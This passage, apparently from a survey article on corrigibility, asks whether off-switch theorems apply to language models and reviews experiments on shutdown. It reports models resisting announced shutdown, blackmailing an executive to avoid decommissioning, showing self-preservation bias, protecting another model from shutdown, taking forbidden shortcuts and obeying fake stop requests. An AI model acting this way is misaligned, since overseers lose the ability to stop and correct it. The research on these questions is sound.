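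| Safe interruptibility | By construction, with probability κ | Proved in the limit, if the stop is an override | Fails: cable | Fails: manipulated operator | Fails: unstoppable helper | Override works, but the agent learns the wrong goal: boat race |
| CIRL | Proved for a rational, informed human; fails if the human errs too often | Same as for obeying | Only while Δ exceeds the gain from damaging it | Fails: operator with three preferences | Open | Fails: sign error |
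| Causal indifference | Proved, if some policy can obey | Proved: no incentive to influence the order | Proved from the order onwards | Fails: manipulated operator | Proved | Proved for any task reward |
| Holtman's layer | Proved, if the reward function survives | Fails if tampering raises output | Fails if disabling it raises output | Fails if the task rewards manipulation | Fails: engine line | Proved for any task reward, if the reward function survives |
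| Thornley's same-length preferences | Open | Open; nearly neutral in grid tests | Fails: cable | Fails if manipulation pays at equal length | Open | Open; needs no uncertainty about the goal |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Proved for one step | Proved for one step | Fails: penalises repair | Proved not to lie, but may select what it says | Assumed | Proved for one step, if errors are small everywhere |

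## Whether the results apply to language models

The designs compared above all assume an agent that maximises a reward or a utility function. Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the network to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust it with human feedback and reinforcement learning. The finished network has no table of Q-values and no explicit prior over what its user wants, so it isn't obvious that theorems about agents with either one apply to it.

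### How the training compares with the premises

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They are mostly on-policy, meaning they learn from attempts that the current model, or a slightly older copy, has just produced.

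Unlike Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, a basic policy-gradient method lets interruptions affect what it learns. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 for finishing a task, and operators interrupt 30% of its training runs, which then score 0. Training will favour any behaviour that makes interruptions rarer, as it did for A2C in the off-switch gridworld.

This matters only if the interruptions happen during training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out that how interventions are treated makes no difference to a policy that has finished training. Closing a chat window doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn from it to prevent interruptions. But the problem returns if the developer later trains the model on records of such sessions.

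A stop order also usually reaches a language model as text. An interruption in the 2016 design replaces the agent's action, but a model that reads "stop now" still chooses its next action. Operators can end the process whatever the model writes, but the theorems don't cover how the model responds to the message.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fits language models no better than safe interruptibility does. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needs a somewhat rational human and a robot that is uncertain about what the human wants. Users of language models are probably about as rational as anyone else. The uncertainty is harder to find in a system trained on a reward model, because the developer fits the reward model beforehand and it then returns a single score for each answer.

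In the running example, where the action is worth 10 or −20, a reward model that averages over both cases gives the action a score of 4, and a policy trained to maximise that score takes it. A robot that remains uncertain which case holds waits for the human and can expect 8. The language model may still learn to ask if the people who compared answers liked questions in similar situations. But it would ask because questions scored well in training, and it may not ask in a new situation where the user's answer would matter more.

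Laidlaw and colleagues name two obstacles to training language models as players in an assistance game instead of with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant would have to make decisions while uncertain about the reward function, which is computationally intractable in general, and the developer would need a model of how people respond to the assistant's actions. RLHF requires neither.

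### Whether a language model can have an incentive

In the theorems, an agent has an incentive to do something if it raises the agent's expected payoff. Nobody programs a language model to calculate expected payoffs before it writes, so one could conclude that the word "incentive" doesn't apply, and that a model arguing against its own shutdown is continuing a pattern from its training text, which contains plenty of fiction about machines that do this.

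A language model can learn from training text to argue for its own continuation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving, and the model then argued this way in a separate set of 36 scenarios about shutdown and replacement. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. The paper states that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive or an objective of self-preservation.

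The opposing answer is that an incentive depends on the agent's situation and training, regardless of what the agent calculates. The evolution strategy that Langlois and Everitt tested never estimates the value of an action, yet it learned to disable its off switch. Someone who assumed that the reward gave it an incentive to do so would have predicted this result. On this view, researchers can test for an incentive by making an action more useful and observing whether the agent takes it more often.

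In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. Some of the tasks involved a machine or a training run that was about to be stopped. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

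Models were clearly more likely to take a shortcut when it was useful. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When they permitted the shortcut but made it useless for the task, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was permitted and useful. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. An expected-utility maximiser would usually take more risks for a more valuable task, but the approved procedure was available in those runs, so the shortcut offered little extra benefit.

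These results support using "incentive" in the second sense. They don't show that the models compare payoffs, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

### Tests with an announced shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether language models resist shutdown. As Thorstad recounts, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 trials and that the highest resistance rate for any model was 97%.

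Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. According to *The Law of Stop*, most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, even though models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message.

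Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, published in 2025, re-examines the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around before complying. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the announcement | 7% |
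| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 episodes. No failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and the researchers allow that a larger sample might contain some failures. Part of the improvement came from telling the model how to comply, because it had sometimes treated the order as an instruction to do nothing.

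Thorstad objects to drawing general conclusions from a single maths task in which resistance did no harm and only one of thirteen models was hard to correct. Newer tests are broader. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session of an AI agent at work and records how a model responds. It tested seven models, each from a different developer, on 150 programming tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, for 63,000 trials in total. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

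Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. The researchers also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake request in a file the model had to read. In the fake-request trials, the right response was to carry on. The command-line results were as follows.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
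|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a low failure rate can mean that a model obeys fake requests too. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request but also most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The off-switch game doesn't have this problem, because only the human can press the switch.

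The test measures only how a model responds once it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition rules out this kind of manipulation. The models might also have recognised the test. Two other language models, acting as judges, found the developer conversations much harder to identify as tests than the standard tasks, and about as hard as real use.

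### Survival, persistence or confusion

Researchers have proposed three explanations for these failures. A model might value its own survival, persist with its task because training rewarded finishing tasks, or misunderstand what its instructions require.

Confusion explains much of the noncompliance. It accounts for the jump from 7% to 100% in Google DeepMind's experiment, where the model was often unsure what the exercise was. In 89% of the episodes where it had advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In Biyani and colleagues' command-line trials, 38.6% of the failures included a statement that the request looked suspicious. But some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request. This happened in 60.8% of the failures in the developer conversations, or about 180 of 21,000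 trials.

Persistence fits many of the remaining cases. In about a quarter of the failures in the developer conversations, the model said that the task came first. Kimi K3 confirmed one shutdown request, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. On software bugs, the overall failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, as expected if a nearer reward is a stronger incentive. On the command-line tasks, however, failures peaked in the middle. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because they may not match the actual cause of a model's behaviour, and in about half of the failures on software bugs the model gave no reason.

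The Kimi case resembles the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, in which each side knows something the other doesn't. An agent that has just finished a repair may know that the repair is done when its operator doesn't. But it could tell the operator and stop, and would lose little by doing so.

The evidence that models value survival for its own sake is weaker. *The Law of Stop* reports a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a simulated company planned to decommission an AI model, and leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the model in this scenario could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, and that some models reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own. It concludes that role-playing and instruction-following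 remain possible explanations.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) measures the bias from models' recommendations instead of asking models about their motives. Each model sees the same comparison of two systems twice. It is told first that it is the system in use, and then that it is the proposed replacement, which always scores slightly better on average. A model shows the bias if it recommends keeping the old system when told it is that system, but recommends installing the new one when told it is the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time, though the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 3.5%. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the rate, for example from 69.8% to 37.9% for one open model.

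This measure can't distinguish a model's wish to survive from a tendency to favor its assigned role. A model assigned the role of replacement isn't facing shutdown when it recommends itself, and a model that argued for whichever role it was assigned would produce the same reversals.

Some resistance to shutdown has nothing to do with a model's own survival. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. When Gemini 3 Flash had a history of friendly interaction with another model, it prevented that model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress finishing a task, so persistence doesn't obviously explain this result either. By contrast, a Google DeepMind team found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the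 prompt emphasised their goals.

How much the distinction between survival and persistence matters depends on what one is worried about. Google DeepMind takes its results as evidence against a survival drive, and the final row of the first table supports this, since the model accepted shutdown once it had nothing left to do. But an agent with no drive to survive, which disables its button only to protect a task worth 10, would have accepted shutdown then too. A commenter on the Google DeepMind article similarly objects that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as the theory predicts, and that explicit instructions only outweigh this reasoning for now. One of the researchers replies that such behaviour depends on the particular task and is no evidence that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

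The experiments so far favour the researcher's narrower reading. They also give no reason to expect that a model will stop if it has a long-running task and unclear instructions, and a developer can't write clear instructions for every situation in advance.

### Models trained or prompted to defer

A few experiments apply ideas from the off-switch game to language models. Overman and Bayati used policy gradient to fine-tune two 30-billion-parameter models to play their oversight game, one as the assistant and the other as the human overseer. The tasks involved simulated software tools and incomplete instructions, such as a request that could lead the assistant to give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The assistant learned to ask and the overseer to intervene mainly at risky points, and together they committed fewer safety violations. On-policy training can therefore produce deference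 if the reward favours it. However, this deference comes from penalties that the designers chose. The overseer was also a language model trained alongside the assistant, so the assistant's habits might suit a human supervisor less well.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson changes the agent's goal. Hudson first lets the agent refuse a shutdown order without losing any reward. If its task is worth 10 and disabling the button loses 1, then leaving the button alone and refusing is worth 10, while disabling it is worth 9. The new goal rewards each action with what it would have been worth if the agent refused the order, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. With a bonus of 0.1, leaving the button alone and accepting is worth 10.1, more than any alternative. The agent receives this reward when it chooses and ignores all later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying on. In a test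 with language models, Hudson applied the idea only through the prompt, and the models became much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. This shows that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, which is easier than training the goal into them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, the closest example of a language model that stays uncertain about θ. REVOIR keeps a weighted list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants. Before acting, it simulates how the user might answer a question and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. This is the calculation behind Δ, except that the assistant consults the user through a question instead of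 an off switch.

In a household planning task with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. The guesses, their weights and the estimated rewards all come from a language model, so REVOIR can be confidently wrong, like any other misspecified value learner.

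Longer reasoning did not make up for the missing calculation in ordinary reasoning models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and were poor at judging when a question would help.
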